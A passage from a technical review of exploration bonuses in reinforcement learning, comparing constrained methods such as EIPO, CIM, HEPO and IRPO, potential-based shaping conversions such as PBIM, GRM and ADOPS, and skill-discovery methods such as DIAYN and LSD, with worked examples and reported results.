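Decoupled-RND often performed well, and it beat EIPO in *Gopher* and in *Venture*, another game where rewards are hard to find. Its penalty had a single fixed weight, and a tuned weight might have done better. The experiment is good evidence that the constraint matters in EIPO, but weaker evidence against similarity penalties in general.

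On *Gopher*, EIPO lost the whole benefit of the bonus and ended slightly below task-only training. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods across all the games in which RND had beaten task-only training, scaling scores so that task-only training counts as 1 and random play as 0. The mean was 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND, but these averages aren't very informative because *Montezuma's Revenge* dominates them. Task-only training scored almost nothing there, so any success becomes an enormous ratio. The medians were 1.13 for EIPO, 1.22 for RND and 1.00 for Decoupled-RND. EIPO seems to keep much of the benefit in games where curiosity helps, and it avoids most of the harm elsewhere.

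### Weaker results with another bonus

EIPO does not depend on RND in principle, so Chen and colleagues also tried it with the curiosity module's prediction-error bonus on six games. They kept the starting λ and step size from the RND experiments. The improvement was less consistent than with RND.

In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so the module gives a large bonus for dying. EIPO reduced the resulting loss but did not remove it. In *Enduro*, a racing game, the bonus conflicted so strongly with the score that EIPO performed poorly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to EIPO being unable to switch the bonus off completely. The effective weight, τ/(1 + λ), has the same limitation because it reaches zero only if λ is infinite. If a bonus is a hundred times too large, λ has to rise to about 99 to correct it, and with small steps this may take longer than the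 training run.

Chen and colleagues could not tell whether RND is the better bonus or whether EIPO's settings have to suit the bonus. If the settings do have to suit it, EIPO still requires tuning λ's starting value and step size for every kind of bonus, but that is much less work than tuning τ for every game.

### CIM's best-so-far constraint

CIM needs only one policy. Zheng and colleagues take the task reward out of the objective and put it into the constraint:

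maximise J_I(d_π) subject to J_E(d_π) ≥ R

Here R is the best task return that any earlier version of the policy has achieved. The agent may seek as much novelty as it can while doing at least as well as it ever has. (Another part of CIM learns skills without task reward and uses a different constraint.)

With a multiplier, the objective becomes J_I + λ(J_E − R). R does not depend on the current policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. Dividing the rest by λ gives J_E + (1/λ)J_I, which is the familiar weighted sum with τ = 1/λ. Zheng and colleagues cap the weight so that it can't explode when λ is close to zero:

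λ ← λ − η(J_E − R), then τ = min(1/λ, 1)

Suppose λ = 1, the step size is 0.5 and the best return so far is 0.8. The next three versions of the policy earn 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Return | Best before it | Change in λ | New λ | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.20 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.15 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.05 | 1.30 | 0.77 |

The first two returns fall short of the target, so the bonus loses weight. The third beats the target, and the bonus regains a little weight. The target is now 0.9, so a later return of 0.8 would break the constraint, though it would have met the old target.

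Zheng and colleagues tested the rule with Liu and Abbeel's nearest-neighbour bonus on four tasks with rare rewards. They report the average reward per episode after training, for a constant τ of 1 and for the adaptive τ:

| Task | Constant weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running two-legged robot (SparseHalfCheetah) | 0.27 | 1 |
| Four-legged robot (SparseAnt) | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Humanoid standing up (SparseHumanoidStandup) | 0.18 | 1 |
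| Grid world (SparseGridWorld) | 0.01 | 1 |

These differences are large, but a constant weight of 1 is a weak baseline because nobody had tuned it to the tasks. In two maze tasks, Zheng and colleagues also tested weights that decayed linearly and exponentially. The adaptive weight outperformed all three fixed schemes, especially in a maze where the agent controlled a simple moving point. With the constant or linearly decaying weight, the agent sometimes reached the target early in training, then lost the ability as the bonus distracted it.

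Every baseline in these tests used a fixed weight or a schedule. Zheng and colleagues cite EIPO but did not run it, so the results don't show which constraint works better.

### Two weaknesses of the best-so-far target

CIM's update rule has two problems that follow from its arithmetic, and Zheng and colleagues did not test for either. The first occurs before the agent has found any reward. Its return and best return are both 0, so the shortfall is 0 and λ does not change. Until the agent finds reward, CIM is therefore a bonus with a fixed weight. If λ starts at 1 or below, that weight is 1, whatever the scale of the bonus. The adaptive rule gives no help when exploration matters most, and the designer still has to choose a sensible scale for the bonus.

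*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* describes a related method, ACWI, which learns a separate bonus weight for each state. A small network raises the weight where a larger bonus tends to precede more task reward, and lowers it elsewhere. ACWI learned faster or more steadily than fixed weights on four MiniGrid tasks. On the fifth task, a large empty room with a distant goal, most episodes earned no task reward, so there was no correlation to learn from. The weights stayed close to their starting value, and ACWI had no clear advantage. ACWI has no constraint or multiplier, so this result is only indirect evidence about CIM, but both methods need some task reward before they can adapt.

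The second problem is noise. A policy's measured return is an average over a limited number of episodes, so it will sometimes be too high by luck. CIM takes the maximum of these measurements, which tends to be one that is too high. Suppose a policy's true return stays at 0.5, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the best of 10 measurements is about 0.65, the best of 100 about 0.75, and the best of 1,000 about 0.82.

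The policy has not become worse, but it now appears to break the constraint at almost every update. After 100 measurements, the average shortfall is at least 0.25. With a step size of 0.5, λ then rises by at least 12.5 over the next 100 updates. Even if λ started those updates at 1, it would end above 13 and τ would be below 0.08, so a few lucky episodes can effectively shut curiosity off.

The rule has no good way to recover from this. λ falls only when the policy sets a new record, and then by η times the improvement. These improvements add up to the final record minus the first one. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.5, λ can fall by a total of at most 0.5 over training, while its increases have no such limit. CIM's weight therefore behaves much like a bonus that decays at a rate set by how often the agent falls short. That may suit tasks with one reward to find, since curiosity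 has little use afterward. It's a poor fit for the maze with the hidden wing, where the agent must accept a lower return for a while to find a better one.

EIPO is less exposed to this bias because it compares two current policies. A return that is low by chance for the task-only policy lowers λ and one that is high by chance raises it, so errors can cancel over time, and no lucky measurement stays in the target forever. However, EIPO requires a second policy and assumes that the two are similar.

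### Making the target less fragile

Measuring each return over more episodes is the simplest remedy. With 16 times as many episodes, the standard deviation in the example drops from 0.1 to 0.025, and the best of 100 measurements drops from 0.75 to about 0.56. But this requires more data, and the record is still slightly too high.

A designer can also require only a fraction of the target. *Trajectory First* (2025) searches for varied ways to carry out a robot task that each reach a set fraction of the best known performance, such as 75%. Multipliers enforce this requirement. Compared with a hand-tuned weight, they caused no loss of performance and gave higher returns on a button-pressing task. They are also more practical, according to the paper, because a user can decide whether 75% is good enough without knowing the scale of the bonus.

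A tolerance works best together with better measurements. In the noisy example, 75% of the more accurate record of 0.56 gives a threshold of 0.42, which the policy's true return of 0.5 comfortably meets. With the original noise, the record is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.56, so the policy still falls short on average.

The target can also come from outside the training run. *Dual-Force* (2025) describes a constraint in which every policy in a diverse set must earn at least a stated fraction of an expert's return. This target doesn't rise with lucky measurements, but it requires an expert. The paper also mentions methods that keep the multiplier within bounds. For CIM, an upper bound on λ would stop τ from shrinking to almost nothing.

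An adaptive multiplier may not be worth using if the measurements are very noisy. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared a fixed λ with one that rose when too few candidate solutions met the constraints. On two test problems, the fixed λ did as well or better, which the paper attributes to noisy estimates in the early rounds. These were optimisation problems without a learning agent, and each had only four runs, so the result is weak evidence for preferring fixed multipliers in constrained intrinsic motivation.

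### Changing what the agent has to beat

EIPO's requirement is easy to meet when task reward alone teaches the agent nothing. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the task-only policy scores almost zero, so matching it is no achievement. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a more demanding comparison for such tasks. Hong and Agrawal also worked on EIPO. The new method, HEPO, concerns heuristic rewards, which are extra rewards that a designer adds to guide learning, such as a payment for keeping a robot upright. The mixed policy must earn at least as much task reward as a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone:

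maximise J_E(π) + J_H(π) subject to J_E(π) ≥ J_E(π_H)

J_H is the heuristic return, and π_H is the policy trained only on it. HEPO also simplifies data collection. Each policy gathers half of the experience at every iteration and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no alternating stages or switching rule.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered heuristic rewards. EIPO outperformed task-only training but not training on the heuristic reward alone. HEPO had a 62% probability of beating the heuristic-only policy, with a confidence interval above 50%. In a test on three tasks, replacing HEPO's reference with a task-only policy notably worsened the results, so the choice of reference explains at least part of the difference between the two methods.

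HEPO also tolerated poor heuristics. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two of these had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. For nine of the twelve, HEPO did significantly better than training on the heuristic alone.

HEPO also works with curiosity, since a novelty bonus can replace the heuristic reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with an RND bonus, HEPO outperformed EIPO. It also roughly matched the score that Burda and colleagues had reported for RND after 2 billion frames, using a fifth as many frames.

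HEPO can't replace EIPO in every task. At the fork, a policy trained only on the bonus takes the corridor and earns no task reward, so the mixed policy only has to earn at least zero, which it can do by taking the corridor too. λ stays at its starting value of 0, and with τ = 1 the agent keeps taking the corridor. HEPO's constraint is useful when the extra reward already leads towards the task, as it does with well-designed heuristics, while EIPO's is useful when the agent can learn something from task reward alone.

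| Method | The task return to match | Policies trained | When the requirement is too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIPO | That of a task-only policy | Two | Task reward alone teaches nothing |
| CIM | The agent's own best so far | One | The agent has found no reward yet |
| HEPO | That of a policy trained only on the extra reward | Two | The extra reward leads away from the task |

Lee and colleagues found that the gap driving the updates to HEPO's multiplier tended to become "explosive", so they used the median of its last eight values, which would also reduce the effect of a single lucky measurement. They give no guarantee that HEPO converges to the best policy, and they note that training two policies may take too much memory for large language models.

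### Keeping the bonus out of the objective

A recent alternative keeps the bonus separate from the task reward, so there is no weight to adjust. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, start from a base policy and make several copies of it. Each copy trains for a few steps, five in their experiments, on its own intrinsic reward. The method (IRPO) then measures how much task reward each copy earns and calculates how a change to the base policy would have changed that amount. It uses these calculations to update the base policy, and copies that earned more task reward influence the update more.

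Suppose a policy has one adjustable number, θ. Task return is highest at θ = 0, but the intrinsic reward pulls θ towards −2. If each training step on the intrinsic reward moves θ a fifth of the remaining distance to −2, five steps take a base policy from θ = 0 to about −1.34, well past the best value. IRPO therefore moves the base policy to about θ = 4.1, so that the same five steps end at 0. It returns the copy of the policy those steps produce and evaluates that copy on task reward alone.

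Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine navigation and robot tasks with rare rewards. It had the best final performance on seven, and one or two other methods did about as well on the remaining two. A baseline variant of RND that adds its bonus to the task reward failed completely on a task where a robot arm reaches for a target. The baselines did not include EIPO or CIM.

IRPO's update is a biased estimate of the true direction of improvement and does not guarantee that the policy improves at every step. When Cho and Tran switched to the unbiased estimate after the agent had started to find rewards, performance fell and became less stable. The method also needs at least one copy to reach a task reward, because otherwise the base policy has nothing to learn from.

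## Can a bonus be designed so that it never changes the best policy?

A multiplier shrinks a curiosity bonus after the bonus has started to reduce task reward. A designer can instead choose a bonus whose total is the same whatever the agent does, so that the best policy depends only on the task reward, however large the bonus is. Ordinary curiosity bonuses don't have this property, but they can be converted into bonuses that do. The proofs for these conversions cover which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent finds it or what it does while learning.

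### Bonuses that cancel

In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle rider earned a bonus for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus again and again, as Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. Their remedy was potential-based shaping, which pays, for each move from state s to state s′,

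F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential Φ measures closeness to the goal, moves towards the goal generally earn a bonus and moves away from it cost something.

Suppose γ = 1 and a route passes through four states with potentials 0, 2, 5 and 0. The bonuses for the three moves are 2, 3 and −5, which add up to 0. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum "telescopes" to the last potential minus the first. Going back from the third state to the second and returning gives bonuses of −3 and 3, so the detour doesn't change the total. With this bonus, an agent riding a bicycle in a circle would lose on one half of the circle what it gained on the other.

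With discounting, the total over T moves is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

At γ = 0.9, the bonuses for the three moves are 1.8, 2.5 and −5. Discounted to the start, they are 1.8, 2.25 and −4.05, which again add up to 0.

The potential must count as zero whenever an episode ends, including when time runs out. Suppose it doesn't, and time runs out while the agent is beside the exit, in the state with potential 5. With γ = 1, its bonuses add up to 5. If the exit has a potential of 0 and a task reward of 1, the agent does better by waiting than by leaving. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives a potential of zero at the end of the episode as the only requirement on Φ in finite episodes. Under this condition, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if Φ is a poor guide to the goal.

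Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. Bahrpeyma points out that this does not make every other bonus harmful. A different form can be safe if the designer assumes more about the environment or the learning process.

In a navigation experiment, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) compared a potential-based distance bonus with a naive one that used the same distances but did not telescope. None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned the task, and the trained policies went in loops in almost every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, the naive bonus totaled 11.0 to 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for the potential-based one.

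### Why curiosity bonuses lack this form

A count bonus of 1/√n is never negative, so nothing later in the episode cancels it. It also depends on history, since the same move into the same cell gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit and 0.5 on the fourth. No fixed Φ can reproduce this. The RND bonus changes similarly as its predictor trains. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that E3B and NovelD, two newer bonuses for novelty within an episode, are not potential-based either and may alter the best policy.

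Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the sum still telescopes when the potential changes during training, as long as the agent leaves each state with the same potential it had on arrival. Bahrpeyma warns that software can break this condition when an agent learns from stored experience. If the program recalculates the potential on arrival but keeps the old one on departure, the terms no longer cancel.

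The bigger problem is that curiosity bonuses reward delay. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show this in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, using a MiniGrid task with a key, a door and a goal worth 1. Their bonus is τ/n for the nth visit to a cell within an episode. When the agent is about to reach the goal, waiting one step reduces its task reward by 1 − γ and adds a bonus of τ/(n + 1), where n counts its visits to the current cell so far. With γ = 0.995 and τ = 0.025, the loss is 0.005, while the bonus is 0.0125 after one visit and still 0.00625 after three. The policy that maximises the sum of task reward and bonus therefore waits beside the goal.

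### Taking the bonus back at the end

The method of Forbes and colleagues, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays the bonus normally until the last step of the episode and then subtracts everything it has paid. If an episode has N steps, numbered from 0, and F_t is the original bonus at step t, the last payment is

F′ = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Suppose an episode has four steps and the first three give bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.3. With γ = 1, the bonus at the last step is −1.8. With γ = 0.9, it is about −2.32, because a later subtraction has to be larger to cancel an earlier bonus.

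Any bonus F_t can be written as a difference of potentials. If U_t is the discounted sum of bonuses from step t onwards, then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}. Setting Φ_t = −U_t gives F_t = γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, although U_t isn't known in advance. Only the end of the episode needs correcting, and the final subtraction does this. From step t on, the remaining bonuses and the final subtraction add up to a fixed amount that offsets the bonuses received before t. The agent can no longer change that amount, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer one action over another.

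The theorem assumes that episodes end and that the bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. RND and the curiosity module meet the second condition. Empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its actions can strongly influence what happens next, generally does not.

Even when the theorem holds, the bonus can still mislead the agent early in training. Most curiosity bonuses are positive, so PBIM rewards the beginning of an episode and heavily penalises the end, where the goal usually is. Forbes and colleagues therefore added a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus before the final correction.

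### How long should the correction wait?

A follow-up paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), generalises PBIM to generalised reward matching (GRM), in which the correction can come after a chosen delay of D steps. With D = 0, the correction cancels each bonus immediately, so the agent receives none. With a delay longer than the episode, GRM is the same as PBIM.

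These are the results on the key-and-door task with γ = 0.995 and τ = 0.025, where an episode can last at most 640 steps:

| Bonus | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary count bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, not normalised | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, 10-step delay, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
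| GRM, 1-step delay, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the ordinary bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal, but by a slow route. The conversions kept most of the benefit and removed much of the delay. PBIM's episodes were still about a third longer than GRM's, although both methods have the same best policy in theory. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, apparently not separate training runs, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

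A correction can also weaken exploration, because once an agent learns to expect it, the bonus no longer gives the agent a reason to seek novelty. Forbes and colleagues accept this, but argue that the delay in PBIM is useful because it makes the correction hard to learn. The bonus can then guide the agent for a while before the agent learns that the correction cancels it. In an easier setting, with γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.005, normalised PBIM took 1.67 million steps to converge, compared with 1.46 million for the ordinary bonus and 2.95 million for task reward alone. PBIM was probably slower than the ordinary bonus because the agent learned about the correction too soon. Its final route was slightly shorter than the ordinary bonus's.

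Forbes and colleagues also tested the methods in a small grid beside a cliff, where the bonus was deliberately unhelpful. In the original PBIM experiment, an agent with a large RND bonus never learned to reach the goal, while one with normalised PBIM matched the agent without a bonus. On a longer cliff, the PBIM agent earned more than the agent trained on task reward alone, but no agent learned a stable route. In the follow-up, which used the same long map, the agent without a bonus did about as well as those with the best converted bonuses. The cliff tests are good evidence that conversion can stop a bonus from distracting an agent, but not that it helps an agent find distant rewards.

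### Failure in Montezuma's Revenge

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversions on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with RND as the original bonus. With PBIM, the agent never scored a point. Episodes can last 4,500 steps and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so at the end of such an episode, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a penalty of more than 10¹⁹. Penalties of about this size did occur, and the agent soon learned to stand still at every step.

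GRM avoids the explosion if the delay is short. A one-step delay worked best in single trial runs, but GRM with that delay still scored significantly below plain RND over ten runs. Forbes and colleagues also tested policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), an earlier method that fades the bonus to zero so that only task reward remains. PIES did well at first, but declined quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

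All of these methods leave the best policy unchanged, but none outperforms an ordinary bonus without that guarantee. The guarantee has little practical value in a game where the agents are still far from the best policy.

### Correcting only the harmful part

The 2025 paper's own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only where it would reverse the agent's preference between actions. ADOPS needs estimates of two kinds of value. V_E is the task return that the agent can expect from its current state, and Q_E is the task return if it takes a particular action first. V_I is the corresponding value for the bonus. For each action, ADOPS calculates

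Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F

If Q_E is below V_E, meaning the action is worse than the agent's usual behaviour at the task, ADOPS can lower the bonus by adding min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise, it can raise the bonus by adding max(0, Ω).

With τ = 1, the corridor in the earlier fork gives 3 units of bonus, and the goal gives 1 unit of task reward plus 0.5 of bonus. If either choice ends the episode and the agent currently goes to the goal, V_E is 1 and V_I is 0.5. For the corridor, Ω = 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0 − 3 = −1.5, so ADOPS cuts the corridor's bonus from 3 to 1.5 − ε, which is ε less than the goal's total of 1.5.

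If the agent currently takes the corridor, V_E is 0 and V_I is 3. ADOPS then raises the goal's bonus from 0.5 to 2, so both choices are worth 3 and the agent has no reason to switch. The tie breaks as soon as the agent sometimes chooses the goal, because V_E rises above 0 and the corridor becomes worse than average. To cover this case, the theorem assumes that training does not settle on a policy when a nearly identical one would be better under any mixture of the two. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learning algorithm explores enough to satisfy this assumption.

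Errors in the value estimates are a more serious concern. In the experiments ε was 10⁻⁷, so even a small error in Q_E or V_I could make the agent prefer the corridor again at the fork. The proof assumes exact values, and Forbes and colleagues extend it to learned ones only by assuming that the estimates converge with bounded error.

ADOPS drops the requirements that episodes end and that bonuses not depend on later actions. It also allows total bonuses to differ between policies, as long as the best policies stay best. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, every version of ADOPS finished with a higher average score than plain RND. The best version phased the correction in during training, because value estimates are poor at the start, and its advantage over RND was statistically significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each). The test covers only one game, and the significance is modest for the best of several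 variants, but the result is a clear improvement on the earlier conversions.

Another approach limits the total bonus an agent can collect. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) defines potentials over the agent's history, or what it knows, instead of its physical state. For example, the potential could be the fraction of a maze's 25 cells that the agent has visited. If we ignore the discount, each new cell adds a bonus of 0.04 once, so the total over all of training can't exceed 1. According to Bahrpeyma's summary of the guarantee, if a potential has an upper bound and only rises during training, the policy's loss of task reward eventually becomes arbitrarily small. This is a weaker guarantee than leaving the best policy unchanged at every stage.

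### Conversion compared with a multiplier

A converted bonus doesn't require an estimate of the best possible return. PBIM and GRM don't need a second policy, as EIPO does, or a record of past returns, as CIM does, so a return that was high by luck can't distort the target. Forbes and colleagues argue that EIPO adds networks, settings and optimisation steps without a general guarantee that the best policy stays the same, whereas PBIM adds almost no computation. ADOPS is somewhat less simple because it relies on separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus.

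Conversion does not remove the need to choose the bonus weight τ. The phased version of ADOPS learned faster in *Montezuma's Revenge* when Forbes and colleagues halved this weight. Adding the same constant to every potential can also affect learning, even though in theory it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which such a shift measurably improved learning with neural networks.

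The main limitation is that conversion preserves only the optimal policy. A multiplier adjusts when the measured return falls during training, though it may do so late. PBIM makes no such adjustment, so an agent can spend a million steps in the corridor, or fall into the pit in every episode, and the theorem still holds. Safety during training therefore needs a separate constraint.

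## What keeps exploration useful when there is no task reward?

An agent that trains without a task reward has no task return to protect, so the constraints in the last two sections don't apply. Researchers instead limit which skills earn a reward. Some methods reward only skills that change the agent's state a lot, so that it can't collect rewards for tiny differences in posture. Others use human knowledge, such as a few videos of unwanted behaviour. Requiring large changes makes skills more dynamic but not safer. Human guidance can make them safer, but it somewhat reduces their variety or requires labelling effort.

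### Distinguishable skills can be almost motionless

DIAYN's mutual-information bonus depends on how well the discriminator predicts the skill code, not on how much the skills differ. Suppose a four-legged robot bends one knee by one degree under code A and by two degrees under code B. A discriminator can always identify the code from the knee angle, so the bonus is log 2, about 0.69. If the robot instead runs ten metres east under code A and ten metres west under code B, the bonus is still log 2.

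Mutual information does not depend on scale, so a large difference gets no bigger a bonus than a small one that the discriminator can reliably detect. Running may even get a smaller bonus, because it is harder to do predictably. If the robot stumbles and the discriminator gives the right code a probability of only 0.9, the bonus drops to log 0.9 + log 2, about 0.59.

In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the states of two standard simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, changed between the start and end of an episode. After training with DIAYN or with DADS, another method based on mutual information, both robots changed their state less than they did when acting at random. More training could also make the skills less useful. On a hurdle-jumping task, skills trained for 2 million episodes did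 worse than skills trained for 500,000.

A common remedy is to give the discriminator only the robot's position on the ground, so the robot has to move to different places for its skills to be recognisable. This requires the designer to know in advance that position matters. It also removes any bonus for skills such as turning on the spot.

### LSD rewards distance

The method of Park and colleagues, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), treats the skill code z as a direction. An encoder network φ turns each state into a vector of the same length as z. The objective is

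maximise the average of (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z

subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Here s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of an episode. The dot product is large when the encoded movement is long and points in the direction of z. The constraint, called a Lipschitz condition, prevents the encoder from placing two states farther apart than they really are. Otherwise, the encoder could raise the score by magnifying a one-degree knee bend a million times. Under the constraint, the score can keep growing only if the robot's state changes more. For example, when z = (1, 0), a state change of 10 units can score at most 10.

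The total splits into a reward for each step:

r_I(s, s′, z) = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

Like potential-based bonuses, these rewards telescope, so without discounting, the robot earns no net reward for running in a circle. But LSD does not set the last potential to zero, so the robot keeps the reward for ending up far away.

In the Ant environment, the robot learned to travel in almost every direction. It went farther than with competing methods, including those that used only position inputs. Removing the constraint drastically reduced the area the robot covered. Adding the constraint to DIAYN did not produce large movements, because DIAYN's objective still did not reward them.

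After training, the agent can also use the encoder to reach a goal g from state s by choosing the code that points from φ(s) to φ(g). Park and colleagues tested this with a point moving on a plane. They trained the agent on ten-step episodes, then set goals up to 80 units away along each axis. LSD reached 92% of them, compared with 15% for DIAYN with position-only inputs.

LSD constrains the encoder, not the robot, so it does not rule out violent movements. When Park and colleagues used 16 separate codes instead of a continuous range, the Ant robot learned five ways of travelling, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

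The continuous version mostly learned to travel. Its encoder almost ignored Ant's leg joints because they swing back and forth, adding little to the distance between the first and last states. For the same reason, walking to a door, looking through it and coming back would earn almost no intrinsic reward, though it might be a useful skill.

The meaning of distance also depends on how the designer puts positions, angles and speeds on a common scale. Park and colleagues warn that distances between camera images may not be meaningful. METRA, a 2023 successor, handles images by measuring distance in time. Its encoder must place consecutive states no more than 1 unit apart.

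### CIM rewards variety within each skill

Mutual information can also be written as

I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s | z)

where H(s | z) is the average entropy of the states that the agent visits within a single skill. The minus sign means that variety within a skill counts against the objective. Zheng and colleagues argue that this discourages wide coverage, and the part of CIM that learns skills without task reward maximises this variety instead.

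The 25-cell maze shows the difference. If four skills each stay in their own corner, the mutual information is log 4, about 1.39. If each skill instead spreads its visits evenly over six cells of its own, the mutual information is still log 4, but H(s | z) rises from 0 to log 6, about 1.79. Maximising H(s | z) alone would go too far, because every skill would then roam over all 25 cells and the codes would mean nothing. CIM therefore adds a constraint:

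maximise H(φ(s) | z) subject to L_a(φ(s), z) ≤ C

L_a is the alignment loss. "Alignment" here means that the encoded movement agrees with the skill code. It has nothing to do with human values. For a step with encoded movement m_i = φ(s′) − φ(s), made under code z_i, the loss is

l_i = −m_i·z_i + log Σ exp(m_j·z_i)

The sum covers the step itself and a sample of steps made under other codes. The loss is small when the step's dot product with its code is much larger than the other steps' dot products with that code. Suppose the step's dot product is 2 and there is one other step. If the other step's dot product with the same code is −1, the loss is about 0.05. If it is also 2, the loss is log 2, about 0.69, because the code doesn't distinguish the two steps.

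Zheng and colleagues show that the mutual information is at least log N − L_a, where N is the number of samples and L_a is the loss. An upper limit on the loss therefore requires skills to stay distinguishable.

Because a skill could also achieve high entropy by moving at random in every direction, CIM measures variety only along the direction of z. It calculates φ(s)·z for each state, and the reward grows with the distance between this number and its nearest neighbours. This is Liu and Abbeel's formula in one dimension.

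Zheng and colleagues never set C, which in theory should equal the lowest achievable loss, a value nobody knows. Instead, their algorithm takes several gradient steps to reduce the loss each time it updates the policy. It doesn't check a threshold or use a multiplier that rises when the skills become hard to tell apart. CIM does use a multiplier in the part that adapts the bonus weight to a task reward.

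### Wider coverage, similar fine-tuning

Zheng and colleagues measured coverage by dividing the ground into squares and counting how many the agent visited in 1,000 episodes. For the walking robots, each square was 2.5 metres wide. The robot-arm tasks, FetchPush and FetchSlide, used smaller squares. These are averages over five runs, with the best of the six baselines in the results table:

| Environment | CIM | Best baseline shown |
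|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,042 | 697 (CIC) |
| Humanoid | 1,135 | 107 (APS) |
| FetchPush | 141 | 154 (Liu and Abbeel's bonus) |
| FetchSlide | 187 | 223 (CIC) |

CIC and APS are skill-discovery methods that also use state entropy. CIM's advantage is very large in Humanoid, a simulated human body whose state has 378 dimensions. CIM has no advantage with the robot arms, where the difference in FetchPush is within the reported spread and CIM clearly covered less in FetchSlide.

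LSD covered only 50 squares in Ant, although Park and colleagues had obtained wide-ranging skills with it. Zheng and colleagues say this is because LSD needs about 400 million samples in Ant, while CIM needs about 20 million. The comparison is therefore evidence that CIM learns faster, but it doesn't show that LSD's skills would stay poor with more training.

The choice of alignment loss strongly affects coverage. When Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a squared error, which pulls the encoded state towards the code itself, coverage in Ant fell from 1,042 to 64. Losses from CIC and BeCL, which also compare each sample with others, gave 746 and 726. But CIC covered only 64 squares in Humanoid despite using a similar loss, so the entropy objective probably matters too.

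The benefit was much smaller when agents went on to learn actual tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and scored each method relative to an expert agent. CIM averaged 0.86 and CIC 0.85, effectively a tie. CIM was better at running and slightly better at walking, while CIC was better at flipping. A designer therefore can't assume that better coverage will lead to much better task performance. CIM's extra coverage may still be useful, though, because the walker was not one of the robots in the coverage tests.

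### Exploring only the relevant dimensions

A designer who knows roughly where useful behaviour lies can leave everything else out of the novelty bonus. Zheng, Ma and Wang (2022) did this in an earlier method also called *CIM*, which measured state entropy in only a few dimensions. Their tasks gave a reward only for reaching the goal, so the agent received none during early exploration.

In their version of Ant, the robot had to run ten metres forwards. They kept only two of its 113 state dimensions, its position along the track and its forward speed, and replaced negative values with zero. All positions behind the start then looked the same, so exploring backwards earned nothing extra. This left a quarter of the two-dimensional space to explore. For a humanoid that had to stand up, they used only its height and upward speed.

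Their restricted bonus was the only one in the comparison that consistently solved all three robot tasks, while Liu and Abbeel's bonus failed all three. The comparison is slightly unfair because the restricted bonus gives the robot information about the goal's direction. Adding the same restriction to other bonuses also helped in HalfCheetah, but the curiosity module still explored poorly in Ant.

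The restriction would be harmful in a maze where the agent must first move backward to make progress. Zheng, Ma and Wang did not search for the best dimensions, which they consider impractical in high-dimensional tasks. Their tasks were simple enough for an obvious guess to work, but in a less familiar task, a designer could easily leave out a dimension that matters.

### Different ways to do a task well

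Where even a crude task reward exists, it can set a minimum standard for every skill. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a set of policies that should differ as much as possible:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, π_n) subject to J_E(π_i) ≥ αJ* for every policy π_i

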